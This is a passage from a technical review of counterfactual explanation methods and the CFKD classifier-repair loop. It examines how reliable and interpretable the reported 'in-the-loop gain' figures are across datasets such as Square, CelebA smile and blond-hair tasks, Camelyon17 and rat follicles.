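Without the smoothed copy, SCE almost never finds a counterfactual, so there is almost nothing to repair the classifier with. Removing the diffusion model, which projects the search onto the data manifold, cuts the gain by about two thirds. Half of the attempts then fail, and most of the remaining flips are adversarial.

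Forcing the counterfactuals to be diverse hardly affects the gain. Without it, the diversity score drops from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the gain only drops from 93.4% to 89.9%. This makes sense because Square has a single confounder, which one counterfactual per image is enough to reveal. A second counterfactual would be more useful for a classifier with several faults, but this experiment did not test one.

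The version without sparsification has the same low diversity as the version without forced diversity, but its gain is 21 points lower, so something other than diversity must explain the loss. Without sparsification, the explainer probably changes the square and the background together. The oracle would then classify the counterfactual as true, because the class-defining feature had changed, and discard it.

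The ablation covers only one artificial dataset, which suits SCE particularly well because the square and the background occupy separate areas, and SCE's masks depend on that separation. It is unclear whether the mechanisms would matter as much on tissue images, where the hospital's colouring covers the cells.

### Do the gains repeat?

The Berlin group compared the same four explainers again in October 2025, in a longer paper on CFKD. The paper reported average group accuracy before and after the repair, and the October 2025 gains in the table below are calculated from those figures. Bender and Morik published a third comparison in January 2026. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) extended that work.

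The table lists the gains for ResNet-18 classifiers. In the blond-hair task, the classifier predicts whether a person in a CelebA photograph is blond, and the confounder is sex. Values after "±" are standard deviations over four runs.

| Task | Published | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with tag | June 2025 | 37.8 | 3.0 | 8.25 | 69.6 |
| Smile with tag | October 2025 | 57.6 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 58.0 |
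| Square | June 2025 | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |
| Square | October 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Square | January 2026 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 88.8 |
| Square | October 2026 | 38.8 ± 38.8 | 69.1 ± 3.5 | 66.3 ± 7.4 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |
| Camelyon17 | June 2025 | 7.0 | −3.8 | 16.3 | 22.0 |
| Camelyon17 | October 2025 | 0.0 | −15.4 | −10.1 | 52.3 |
| Camelyon17 | October 2026 | 7.4 | −3.9 | 15.3 ± 3.1 | 22.2 |
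| Blond hair | January 2026 | 19.9 | 18.3 | −5.6 | 23.4 |
| Blond hair | October 2026 | 7.1 | 16.0 | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 23.4 |

SCE has the highest gain in every row, but the size of its lead varies. On the smile task, it was 32 points ahead of ACE in June 2025 and 0.4 points ahead in October. The October difference corresponds to 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which is too small to interpret without repeated runs. On Camelyon17, SCE's gain more than doubled between the same two months.

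The order of the other three is not stable, and each comes second in at least one row. FastDiME's gain changed sign between June and October 2025, going from slightly harmful to very helpful on Square and from helpful to harmful on Camelyon17. A reader of only one of these papers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which older explainer to use.

### What differed between the comparisons

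Some of the disagreement is to be expected, because the researchers did not run the same experiment each time.

The spurious correlation between hospital and diagnosis on Camelyon17 was weaker in October 2025, when the two matched in 98% of training images, than in June 2025 and October 2026, when they matched in all of them. The June 2025 and October 2026 results agree to within about a point for every explainer, and the October 2025 results differ from both. The weaker correlation might explain why SCE did better in October 2025, since a few real counterexamples make the repair easier, but it does not explain why FastDiME did worse.

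Bender and colleagues do not give the strength of the correlation for the smile task or Square in June 2025, so these comparisons may also have used different settings.

The June 2025 gains are in plain accuracy, while the later ones are in average group accuracy. The two are the same on balanced test sets, so the change in measure probably explains little of the difference.

For the repair loop in October 2026, Bender and colleagues generated 800 counterfactuals for training and 200 for validation, and retrained the classifier once. Before the teacher judged the images, two automatic checks removed any that had not changed the classifier's prediction or did not look like the rest of the data. The algorithm that Bender and Morik published in January has no such checks.

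A change of this kind could explain the most surprising result in the table. DiME's gain on Square was zero in two comparisons and 9.3% in another, but 69.1% in October 2026. The standard deviation of that last figure is only 3.5 points, so the increase is unlikely to be luck. DiME had not become much better at finding counterfactuals either, since only 8% of its images led to a flip that also worked on a retrained copy, compared with about 9% in June 2025. This suggests that the higher gain came from the loop rather than the explainer.

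Bender and colleagues concede that a few reasonable counterfactuals may be enough for a large improvement on simple datasets. If so, a high gain on Square is weak evidence that an explainer works reliably, since the explainer may have failed on nine images out of ten.

### How much is chance?

The first three comparisons report no repeated runs or margins of error for the gain. Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the images, and a number called the seed fixes them. Repeating the experiment with several seeds shows how much a score depends on these choices.

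Bender and colleagues first did this in October 2026, running every explainer on Square with four seeds. SCE was very consistent, with a standard deviation of one point. ACE had a mean gain of 38.8% and an equally large standard deviation. Two runs with no gain and two with a gain of about 78% would produce these figures. Whatever the four values were, a single run of ACE on Square is almost no help in predicting the next one. ACE's zeros in the earlier comparisons may have been bad luck.

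The repeated runs also support the earlier finding about diversity. On Square, SCE's diversity score averaged 73 with a standard deviation of 42 points, while its gain barely changed.

On the real photographs and tissue images, FastDiME has four runs, but ACE, DiME and SCE have only one each because a single seed takes days of computing time. On one high-end graphics processor, SCE produces about 0.02 counterfactuals per second, so 1,000 of them take nearly 14 hours. SCE's lead on these datasets is based on single runs. On blond hair, for example, SCE scored 23.4% and DiME 16.0%, but nobody has measured how much either figure would vary between runs.

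The comparisons are also less independent than the number of papers suggests. The January 2026 gains for ACE, DiME and SCE on Square are identical to those from October 2025, so Bender and Morik probably reused the earlier runs. SCE's figure for blond hair is 23.4% in both January and October 2026, and the group's October 2025 accuracies give the same figure. The June 2025 and October 2026 results on Camelyon17 agree closely, but for ACE, DiME and SCE this may be because the group rescored old runs. FastDiME's four seeds do lend the agreement some support.

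### A figure that may be a misprint

FastDiME's gain on Square is 75.7% according to the October 2025 accuracies and 8.8% according to Bender and Morik. The two experiments appear to be the same. The group described the first as having a correlation of 0.96, and Bender and Morik described theirs as having 98% of the images follow the usual pattern. With classes of equal size, these are two ways of stating one setting:

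correlation = 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

Bender and Morik also state that they reused the CFKD settings from October 2025, and their other three gains match the earlier ones. If they copied those gains from the earlier experiment, FastDiME's should match too, so one of its two values may be a misprint. A new run with a different seed could also explain the discrepancy, given how much ACE's results varied.

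It is hard to tell which value is right. A gain of 8.8% would mean FastDiME raised the classifier's accuracy from 51.1% to about 55.4%, but the October 2025 paper reports an accuracy of 88.1%. Bender and Morik's table lists 75.7%, but for a version of their own explainer.

The extended paper from October 2026 replaces the 8.8% with 66.3%, an average over four seeds that is much closer to the October 2025 value. However, DiME rose from zero to 69.1% in the same runs, so the new figure may reflect the changed loop rather than a correction. Neither value is a good basis for judging FastDiME until someone repeats the older set-up.

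### Who designed the test, and who won it

The Berlin group that proposed in-the-loop gain also designed SCE, the explainer that won its comparison. The group ran ACE, DiME and FastDiME in its own repair loop, but other researchers had developed those explainers, mainly to produce small and realistic changes. This could favour SCE even without bad faith, because people know their own method best and the loop's settings come from experiments in which SCE was the explainer.

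The conflict is most obvious in the companion scores. Bender and colleagues first listed the qualities an explanation should have, then built SCE to provide them and defined scores to measure them. The smoothed copy is meant to improve the non-adversarial rate, the repeated use of RePaint to improve sparsity, and the lock to improve diversity. High scores show that these mechanisms work as intended, but they don't show that the counterfactuals are useful.

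Gain is less circular than the companion scores because it ends with a count of correct answers on test images that no explainer has influenced. Bender and colleagues ranked it above all of them for this reason in October 2026. They pointed out that an adversarial pattern that fools every network trained on the same data could score well on the other measures. They suspected SCE itself of something similar on the blond-hair task. Its edits flipped the model's prediction for nearly all the photographs and also worked on a retrained copy of the model, but they often painted masks and textures onto the faces.

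By then the group was promoting a newer explainer, DiDAE, which edits an image's representation inside a foundation model. Its gains were 77.0% on Square, 35.5% on blond hair and 35.0% on Camelyon17, which is lower than SCE on Square and higher on the other two. The Camelyon17 comparison is uncertain because DiDAE's standard deviation there is 10 points and SCE was run only once. The group did report DiDAE's lower score on Square, and it called gain "coarse and teacher-dependent" in the same paper.

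An independent test would be more informative than another comparison by the Berlin group. The group has released its code, including a script for reproducing the October 2026 results, but no outside team is known to have reported an in-the-loop gain for any explainer.

The closest outside work is *LeapFactual*, by Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They also used counterfactuals as training data and found that this improved the classifier, but they chose the images in almost the opposite way to CFKD. They argue that most explainers stop as soon as the classifier's decision flips, which can happen before the image belongs to the new class. Their explainer changes the image further, and they add images for which the new label is correct. Recent versions of CFKD discard such images and keep those for which the classifier's new label is wrong.

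LeapFactual has no gain score of its own. Bender and colleagues instead tested an older explainer, the diffusion autoencoder, to represent a group of methods that includes LeapFactual, reasoning that each method in the group finds only one direction of change per classifier. The diffusion autoencoder flipped no images on Square in any of its four runs. This is weak evidence about LeapFactual, because Cao and colleagues built it on a different kind of generative model.

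## Does the gain come from the explanation or from something else?

A positive gain shows that the student makes fewer mistakes after the loop, but the loop does more than explain the student's decisions. It also adds images to the training set, passes on the judgements of a better-informed network, and draws on what a generative model has learned. These could reduce the student's errors even if the counterfactuals misrepresented how it decides. Bender and colleagues, who introduced the score, wrote that a positive gain means the explanations "contain useful information for identifying and fixing errors in a model". An experiment can support that reading only if it rules out these other sources of improvement.

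### Extra training images

In October 2025, Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with several other ways of repairing a model. One of them, diffusion augmentation, makes random variations of the training photographs with the same diffusion model the explainer uses, but it doesn't use the student, and no teacher judges the results. The table gives the gains, in percent, calculated from their accuracies. It also includes GroupDRO, a training method that focuses on whichever of the four groups the model classifies worst.

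| Method | Square | Smile with tag | Blond hair | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion augmentation | 7.8 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GroupDRO | 20.9 | 10.3 | 1.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| CFKD with SCE | 88.8 | 58.1 | 23.4 | 52.3 | 52.8 |

On the smile task, random variations raised accuracy from 51.3% to 63.1%, removing 24% of the student's errors. In the same paper, counterfactuals from DiME and FastDiME removed slightly fewer (22% and 19%), even though those explainers had an oracle to judge their images. A gain of around 20% on this task is therefore no evidence that an explainer has found the fault. Random variations may help because the diffusion model redraws small details such as the tag, whose opacity then varies from copy to copy.

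Extra images cannot explain most of SCE's gain. It was more than twice the gain from random augmentation on the smile task and eleven times as high on Square.

The three zero gains, on blond hair, Camelyon17 and the follicles, are harder to interpret. Accuracy after augmentation matched the original to the decimal, which rarely happens when someone retrains a network. Perhaps the researchers kept the version with the best validation accuracy, and this was the original classifier. If the validation images were poisoned, that rule would tend to reject any classifier that had started to ignore the confounder. The zeros would then be weak evidence about whether the extra images could have helped.

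### The oracle's knowledge

Information about the confounder can reduce errors without any explanation. When the researchers gave GroupDRO a correct group label for every training image, it removed 39% of the errors on Camelyon17, while none of the three older explainers achieved a positive gain there in the same paper. CFKD receives no group labels, but its oracle has learned from data without the spurious correlation, so it has similar information in another form. Delzer and Bender describe the whole procedure as the teacher transferring its knowledge to the student.

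Some of this knowledge is unrelated to the planted confounder. In October 2025, Bender and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation on the smile task and on Square. At a correlation of zero, the four groups are equally common and there is no planted fault to repair, yet CFKD still improved the student. They concluded that some of the gain must come from knowledge about other, unknown confounders.

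Part of the gain may be ordinary knowledge distillation. The student learned from 1,000 images, while the oracle learned from an extended dataset. A small model often improves when it learns from a better-trained one, whether or not it has a particular fault. If that happened here, an experimenter would measure a positive gain even for a student with no fault for an explanation to reveal.

At the other extreme, the researchers made the correlation complete, so that every smiling face in the training data had one kind of tag and every unsmiling face had the other. This data alone can't show whether the label "smiling" refers to the mouth or the tag. CFKD still worked, so the missing information must have come from outside the training data, and the oracle is the obvious source. The explainer contributed images that broke this pairing of tag and mouth, which the oracle could then judge. Gain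 measures the combined effect of the explainer and the oracle, so a single score doesn't show how much each contributed.

On Square, an artificial dataset, the researchers also tried the mask-based teacher, which only knows where the class-defining feature is. This teacher has no broader skill to pass on, but it also improved the student, though less than the oracle did. This suggests that the oracle's general skill is not essential and that some of the gain comes from the explainer, at least on this dataset.

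### What the random teacher shows

Bender and colleagues tested the random teacher, which judges at random, on Square. After one round, the student's performance had fallen to chance level. They took this as proof that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and "not mere data augmentation".

The collapse shows that wrong labels do damage. Suppose an explainer makes 500 true and 500 false counterfactuals. A random teacher that follows the published pseudocode would accept about 250 of each and give them their original labels. Those labels would be correct for the false counterfactuals, where the square's brightness has not changed, but wrong for the true ones, where the square has gone from bright to dark and is still labeled "bright". Under the version of CFKD that adds true counterfactuals with the new label, a random teacher would mislabel about half of all the images.

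The outcome also depends on the student. The correlation in this experiment was only 0.6, meaning 80% of the images followed the usual pattern, so the student probably used the square's brightness as well as the background. If a student relied on the background alone, nearly every counterfactual would be false and nearly every original label would still be right. Under the pseudocode, a random teacher would then discard half of the useful images and do little other harm. The main experiments, with a correlation of 0.96, are much closer to this case.

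So the control rules out that any added image helps, whatever its label. It doesn't show whether more ordinary images, correctly labelled, would have helped as much as counterfactuals, because the oracle and the random teacher judged the same counterfactuals.

### Knowledge built into the explainer

An explainer can also add knowledge that is missing from the student's training data. The clearest case is DiDAE, a three-step explainer that Bender and Morik published in January 2026.

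1. A foundation model converts the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A fixed dictionary splits the embedding into components, each of which ideally stands for one property of the image, and DiDAE changes one component.
3. A diffusion model turns the changed embedding back into an image.

DiDAE has two ways of making the change. Component reflection reverses the sign of a component, for example from a dark background to a bright one. It never consults the student. Boundary inversion first fits a simple linear model that imitates the student's decisions from the embeddings. It then moves the embedding z along the component's direction v until the imitation's score has the same size and the opposite sign:

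z′ = z − 2 · (w·z / w·v) · v

Here w is the list of weights in the linear imitation, and w·z is its score. If the score is 3 and the imitation responds to background brightness with a strength of w·v = 1.5, the embedding moves 4 units along the background direction. If the strength is only 0.1, the embedding has to move 60 units, which would probably produce an unrealistic image. The student therefore determines how far each edit goes, while the foundation model and the dictionary determine which edits are possible.

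The gains came from boundary inversion. Bender and Morik used reflection to identify spurious components, then generated counterfactuals by boundary inversion and retrained the students on them. DiDAE used the student when it produced these gains, and they report no gain for the mode that doesn't use the student.

On Square, however, DiDAE had a large advantage because the researchers had trained its foundation model to predict the four quantities used to generate each picture (the square's two coordinates, its brightness and the brightness of the background). The confounder was one of these, so DiDAE could already distinguish it from the other three before being applied to the student. DiDAE's gain was 82.6%, close to SCE's 88.8%, although only 17.5% of its attempts led to a flip that also worked on a retrained copy of the student. This share, which Bender and Morik call the non-adversarial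 flip rate, was 36% for SCE.

A second version of DiDAE found its dictionary without using the known quantities and still gained 75.7%. But it used the same foundation model, so the seven-point difference reflects only the better dictionary. Measuring the effect of the head start would require repeating the test with a foundation model that had never seen the true quantities. The blond-hair task comes closer to this, because there DiDAE used CLIP, a general-purpose image model. DiDAE gained 20.4% on that task, and SCE gained 23.4%.

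Some of DiDAE's gain could also come from images that help the student without explaining its decisions. If DiDAE brightens the background and the student's decision stays the same, the image isn't a counterfactual, but it may still show a rare combination with the correct label. The January 2026 algorithm adds every image whose class-defining feature is unchanged according to the teacher, without checking whether the student's decision flipped.

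Bender and Morik's projection experiment provides more evidence about the value of knowing the confounder. Here the students were linear classifiers that took the foundation model's embeddings as input. Projection removes the confounder's component from the embeddings. It generates no training images and does not depend on what the student has learned.

| Method | Square, accuracy | Square, gain | Blond hair, accuracy | Blond hair, gain |
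|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 73.4 | – | 55.0 | – |
| Projection | 87.6 | 53.4 | 66.8 | 26.2 |
| CFKD | 92.4 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 38.4 |

Deleting one component gave about three quarters of CFKD's gain on Square and two thirds on blond hair. Someone still has to identify the component to delete, which Bender and Morik did by looking at reflected images. Those images show how the foundation model represents pictures in general, not how a particular student decides. They attribute CFKD's advantage to redundancy. A foundation model may store the same property along several directions, so deleting one leaves the others, while an edited picture changes them all at once. That is a good argument for training on edited pictures, but it would apply equally to pictures edited by hand.

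### Adversarial training

An adversarial example with the correct label can still be useful training data, and training on such images is an established technique called adversarial training. A loop that feeds them to the student might produce a gain even though a person who compared the images would learn nothing.

Counterfactuals and adversarial examples are closely related. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Timo Freiesleben that treats adversarial examples as counterfactuals that the model misclassifies. Every false counterfactual in CFKD fits this description, so in this sense CFKD is adversarial training with larger changes. *Counterfactual Training* itself distinguishes the two by size and counts a change as adversarial only if it stays below a small limit for every feature. Retraining does not require the changes to be visible, although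 a person who wants to understand the student needs to see them.

Their own method shows how to separate the two effects. It searches for counterfactuals while the model is still training and uses them in two ways. The finished counterfactuals help make the model's representation of each class resemble real members of that class. The unfinished ones, which have barely changed, serve as adversarial examples with their original label. In an ablation, the researchers trained models with only one of the two parts. The adversarial part alone made the models more robust against attacks and often made later counterfactuals more realistic, especially on real-world tabular data such as credit records. Using both parts gave the most consistent results.

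Tiny changes can therefore improve a model in some respects, but it is less clear that they would raise a gain score. Gain is calculated from errors on ordinary test images, and accuracy on ordinary data stayed about the same for most of the researchers' datasets. The researchers also did not plant a confounder, so the experiment does not show whether adversarial examples can stop a model from relying on one.

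The closest evidence on the gain itself comes from the version of SCE without a diffusion model, which still had a gain of 32.8% on Square. About 20% of its attempts gave a sound flip, meaning one that also worked on a retrained copy, and 28% gave an adversarial one. Perhaps the sound flips produced the whole gain, since a few good images help a lot on a dataset as simple as Square, or perhaps the adversarial flips contributed too. The researchers could have found out by retraining the student on each kind separately.

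### An editor that never consults the model

In an extreme case, a program could take each of the 800 training photographs in the smile task, replace a bold tag with a faint one or vice versa, and keep the label. It would contain no explainer and would never run the student.

| Group | Original images | Images added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, bold tag | 392 | 8 | 400 |
| Smiling, faint tag | 8 | 392 | 400 |
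| Not smiling, bold tag | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| Not smiling, faint tag | 392 | 8 | 400 |

The tag now carries no information about the smile. A student that retrains on these images should lose most of its dependence on the tag, so the program would have a high gain. But the program would produce the same images for a student that relied on hair colour, or for one that had no fault, so the images cannot explain any of these students.

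*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) contains a proof that such editing works in the ideal case. Suppose the confounder C has K possible values, and an editor can show every training example as it would look under each of them. Averaging over these versions gives a distribution without the spurious correlation:

P⊥(X, Y) = (1/K) · Σ P(X, Y | do(C = c))

X is the input, Y is its class, and do(C = c) means setting the confounder C to c for every example. Neither the class nor the part of the input that defines it depends on the confounder, so their relation is the same in every version. The best classifier for the average of these versions therefore uses only the class-defining part, and no other classifier has a lower worst-case error when the link between class and confounder changes. With perfect edits and unlimited data, training on the edited examples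 amounts to training on this average distribution. The proof requires knowing the confounder, but it doesn't require a faulty classifier to explain.

Language researchers have worked for years with editors that don't use the model being improved. They create counterfactually augmented data by making small changes to a text until its correct label changes, for example by turning a positive film review into a negative one. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers do this in a 2020 paper that started much of the later work. CFKD's false counterfactuals, by contrast, change the model's output but not the correct label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) automated the editing with a language model. A sentiment classifier trained on the results did better on most unfamiliar kinds of text than one trained on the crowd workers' edits. The editor had learned about positive and negative language from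 a separate dataset, and it made the edits without using the classifier being improved.

Editing of this kind can also fail. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that it can keep a model from learning reliable features that the editors happened not to change, and can make existing spurious correlations worse. They blame a lack of variety in the edits. Edits chosen without looking at the model help only if the person choosing them already knows, or happens to guess, what needs changing. The imaginary program, for example, works because its programmer knew about the tag.

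CFKD's oracle rule offers some protection because it keeps an image only if student and oracle disagree, so the selection depends on the student even if the editing does not. The rule would keep nearly all the tag-swapped images if the student depends on the tag, but it would reject them if the student relies on the mouth, and the program's gain would then be close to zero. An image that passes shows that swapping the tag changed this student's decision, but the gain still comes from the programmer's knowledge and the filter. A teacher that only checks whether the class-defining feature has changed does not provide this protection.

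### Can fidelity scores close the gap?

A defender of gain can reply that it was meant to test actionability, not fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model. Bender and colleagues presented it that way in June 2025 and reported it alongside separate fidelity scores, such as the non-adversarial rate and the dominant rate. An explainer would have to do well on all of these measures.

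Bender and Morik's results give this reply some support. Among the five explainers they tested on standard networks, those with a higher non-adversarial flip rate also had a higher gain on both Square and blond hair, apart from a tie at zero. Altmeyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own form of training. Counterfactuals were most useful when they came from a generator designed to reflect what the model has learned, and often helped less when the generator relied on a separate model of the data. However, Altmeyer and colleagues measured whether training made counterfactuals more realistic, and did not test whether it reduced errors caused by a confounder.

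However, differences in flip rate match differences in gain poorly. On blond hair, SCE had a non-adversarial flip rate of 92% and DiME of 20%, but their gains were only five points apart. On the linear classifiers for Square, the version of DiDAE with the lower flip rate (10.0% against 22.5%) even had the higher gain (74.4% against 70.4%).

The tag-swapping program would also pass the fidelity tests, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the student bases 90% of its decisions on the tag. Most swaps would flip its decision, and most of those flips would also work on a retrained copy, because the copy imitates the same dependence. The program changes the tag every time, so its dominant rate would be 100/90 = 111%. Its diversity would be zero because it makes only one kind of change, but that would hardly distinguish it from DiME and FastDiME, which scored 0.0% and 0.1% for diversity on the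 smile task with a ResNet-18.

The scores fail here because they test the program on a single student, and its one fixed edit happens to match that student's fault. Testing it on a second student that had learned to look at the mouth would expose this, because almost none of the program's images would flip that student's decision. A faithful explainer would change the mouth instead. The Berlin group's pictures from before and after a repair are an informal version of this test, and SCE passes it in the examples they chose. Counting how often an explainer passes, over many images and several students with different known faults, would give a proper fidelity score.

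Reading gain alongside fidelity scores is therefore sensible and guards well against adversarial images, but it cannot show how much of a particular gain is due to the explanation. Measuring that requires experiments that remove the explanation and keep everything else the same.

### The missing controls

Researchers in neighbouring fields have run similar experiments, sometimes with disappointing results. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) studies models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding counterfactual examples to the training data improved performance on unfamiliar data, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples worked just as well. The counterfactual examples could also make the models less robust on deliberately difficult test cases.

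*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) compared language models trained on classification examples with written explanations, with random words in place of the explanations, and with neither. The random words improved performance too, though less than the real explanations did. Without the random-word comparison, the researchers would have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

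*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides the parts of an image whose removal would push the model towards a wrong class, fills the gaps, and trains the model on the result with the original label. The paper tests a CLIP classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, on drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects. Choosing the regions by a counterfactual search raised accuracy from 31.6% to 34.8%, and filling the gaps with a mixture of blurred, averaged and low-detail content raised it further to 49.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came with the better filling, though on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset, most of it came from the search. The ablation has no version that applies the better filling to randomly chosen regions, so we cannot tell from it whether the search was necessary.

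Four controls would separate the possible sources of an in-the-loop gain. In each, the oracle judges the images, and the retraining settings stay the same.

| Images added to the training data | What a gain close to CFKD's would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random diffusion variations of the training images | The oracle's knowledge is enough without counterfactuals |
| Counterfactuals made for a model with a different fault | The images need not describe this student |
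| Pixel-level adversarial examples for this student | The repair does not need changes that people can see |
| DiDAE images made by reflection | The explainer's own knowledge is enough |

A control that uses **ordinary images with an oracle** should match CFKD in both the number of images added to the training data and the number of judgements the oracle makes, because CFKD discards some of the images the oracle has judged. The source of the images also matters. Among 400 new photographs from the poisoned source, only about eight would show a rare combination of smile and tag, so the control would be too weak. About 200 of 400 unpoisoned photographs would show one, and the experiment would mostly measure the value of unpoisoned data. Random variations of the existing training images avoid both problems. Bender and colleagues already had the program to make them, and would only have needed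 to show them to the oracle.

**Counterfactuals from another model** are the most direct test of whether the explanation has to be about this student. The other model must have a different fault. A second network trained on the same tagged photographs would probably depend on the tag too, so its counterfactuals would help the first student simply because the two share a fault. A classifier that recognises smiles by another confounder, such as hair colour, would be better. The oracle should check only whether the mouth has changed. If it compared its answer with the student's, it would select images that happened to suit this student, which would reintroduce information about the student.

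If these foreign counterfactuals gave almost no gain while the student's own gave a high one, this would be strong evidence that the explanation matters. If both gave the same gain, the score would be measuring how useful the counterfactuals are as training data in general.

Time is an obstacle for some of these experiments because SCE takes hours to make enough counterfactuals. The reflection test would be much faster. DiDAE already has the mode that ignores the student, and at the speed Bender and Morik measured, about 64 images per second, it could produce 1,000 images for Square in about 16 seconds.

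## Which model errors and uses lie outside the test?

The missing controls would make a gain easier to interpret, but they would not let researchers calculate one for more models. Calculating a gain requires a known fault, test data without that fault, and a teacher who can judge the counterfactuals. A developer who uses explanations to look for a hidden fault often has none of these.

### What the test presupposes

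Researchers need to know the fault because they build the test set around it. Delzer and Bender could make the tags unrelated to smiling in their test photographs only because they had pasted in the tags themselves. An "unpoisoned" test set is therefore free of one spurious correlation but may still contain others that nobody has noticed.

The oracle depends on the same knowledge, since it is trained on unpoisoned data. Bender and colleagues conceded in 2023 that a developer with such data would not need the student. This does not matter in a laboratory test that only compares explainers, but developers who rely on the results have to assume that an explainer that did well on the fault used in the test will also do well on the faults in their own models.

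When Bender and colleagues introduced the gain in June 2025, they reported no gain for two of their six tasks because they had not planted a confounder in them. In one of them, the blond-hair task, SCE had apparently exposed a real fault, the classifier's reliance on male and female features, but got no score for it. They reported a gain for this task only after resampling the photographs to control how often hair colour and sex occurred together.

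### The rat follicles

The follicle project, which led the group to develop CFKD, had neither unpoisoned data nor an oracle. The industrial partner supplied 1,600 examples and a detection model with high test accuracy. Heatmaps did not reveal what the model relied on, but counterfactuals for a second classifier pointed to follicle size.

Bender and colleagues acted as the human teacher themselves, in three rounds of 100 counterfactuals each. They had no unpoisoned test set, so they could report only before-and-after pictures, in which the explainer switched from follicle size to granulosa cells. The pictures suggest that the classifier changed its strategy but don't show how many more follicles it classified correctly.

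For their October 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues assembled a set of 1,507 images with labels for both the follicle's stage and its size.

| Group | Images | Share | Accuracy if only size counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, primordial | 776 | 51.5% | 100% |
| Large, growing | 459 | 30.5% | 100% |
| Large, primordial | 155 | 10.3% | 0% |
| Small, growing | 117 | 7.8% | 0% |

A classifier that looked only at size would be right on 82% of these images, but its average group accuracy would be 50%. The real classifier's average group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 83.9% after CFKD, a gain of 53%. The researchers could calculate the gain only because they already knew size was the confounder, which the counterfactuals had suggested two years earlier. The gain measures how well CFKD repaired the fault but doesn't count the discovery of it.

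The classifier's accuracy before repair is also uncertain. Delzer and Bender give its average group accuracy as 72.5%, which would reduce the gain to 41%. Their figure after CFKD is again 83.9%, and three other repair methods also have the same scores in both papers, so the two papers probably report the same repairs with different baselines. The test set was also small, with about 150 images, a tenth of the total, so accuracy in each rare group depends on a few dozen images at most. In a group of 25, misclassifying one more image lowers average group accuracy by one percentage point.

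### Feedback accuracy as a substitute

A developer without unpoisoned data still has to decide which version of the retrained student to keep. Validation accuracy is a poor guide if the validation images are poisoned too, because it may fall while the student improves. In 2023, Bender and colleagues proposed instead using feedback accuracy, which is the share of the validation images' counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true.

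Suppose an explainer makes 200 counterfactuals from validation photographs before the repair, and the teacher accepts 30 of them, a feedback accuracy of 15%. If the teacher accepts 150 out of 200 after the repair, feedback accuracy has risen to 75%. It is expected to rise because, once the student relies on the mouth, the explainer has to change the mouth to flip the student's decision, and the teacher will accept the result.

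The researchers tested this on a blond-hair classifier with an artificial confounder, a slight change in brightness that matched the hair colour in every training image. At first, validation accuracy was higher than even the oracle's test accuracy. During the repair, feedback accuracy moved in the same direction as accuracy on unpoisoned images, while validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction. The oracle, the human teacher and the cluster-based teacher gave similar results.

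The same pattern appeared in images of colorectal tissue, where stain strength was correlated with the class. Feedback accuracy, unlike validation accuracy, peaked at the same point as accuracy on unpoisoned images. These curves support using the measure to choose between versions of a student, although they cover only two datasets and come from the group that proposed it.

Feedback accuracy depends on the same explainer and teacher that guided the repair, so it can miss faults that the explainer doesn't show or the teacher doesn't recognize. In Bender and colleagues' June 2025 test on Square, none of DiME's successful counterfactuals changed the background, even though the student mainly relied on it. A teacher that sees only pictures in which the square has changed will tend to accept them, so feedback accuracy could be high even if the student still relies on the background. Similarly,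 a pathologist who judged follicles by size would approve of a classifier that did the same.

Feedback accuracy will also be low, even for a sound student, if the explainer produces adversarial images, because an oracle will reject most of them. Feedback accuracy therefore cannot replace the gain for comparing explainers, since changing the explainer changes the measure itself.

### How the planted fault affects the score

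In October 2025, Bender and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious correlation on Square and the smile task. As it became stronger, the unrepaired student's accuracy fell sharply, while accuracy after CFKD stayed almost constant on Square and fairly stable on the smile task. The gain therefore increases with the strength of the planted fault even if the repaired student is no better. For example, a student that reaches 90% accuracy after repair has a gain of 50% if it started at 80%, but 78% if it started at 55%.

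The researchers also varied the number of images while keeping the correlation at 0.96. CFKD already worked well with 1,000 images and improved with more. The unrepaired student and two rival repair methods did badly with few images and improved faster as the number grew, but they remained below CFKD. This is plausible because at this correlation only 20 of 1,000 images break the usual pattern, compared with 200 of 10,000, and ordinary training benefits from the extra exceptions. CFKD's advantage is greatest when data is scarce and the correlation is strong, and the researchers use such conditions for their main comparisons.

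The type of student also matters. On Camelyon17, the researchers compared a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with classifiers built on UNI, a foundation model for tissue images. The gains below are calculated from the reported accuracies, and all figures are percentages.

| Student | Before CFKD | After CFKD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 52.3 |
| UNI with fine-tuning | 67.9 | 70.6 | 8.4 |
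| UNI without fine-tuning | 70.6 | 75.2 | 15.6 |

A high gain on a small network is a poor predictor of what the same procedure would achieve on a classifier built on a foundation model.

### CFKD against other repair methods

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study is the broadest comparison of CFKD with other repair methods. It covers nine set-ups, each with one ResNet-18 student. Four datasets each come in two versions of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, two of the four groups are rare, as in the smile task described earlier. In the asymmetric version, the confounder is evenly distributed in one class and almost absent from the other, which leaves a single rare group. The ninth set-up uses the follicle images in their natural proportions.

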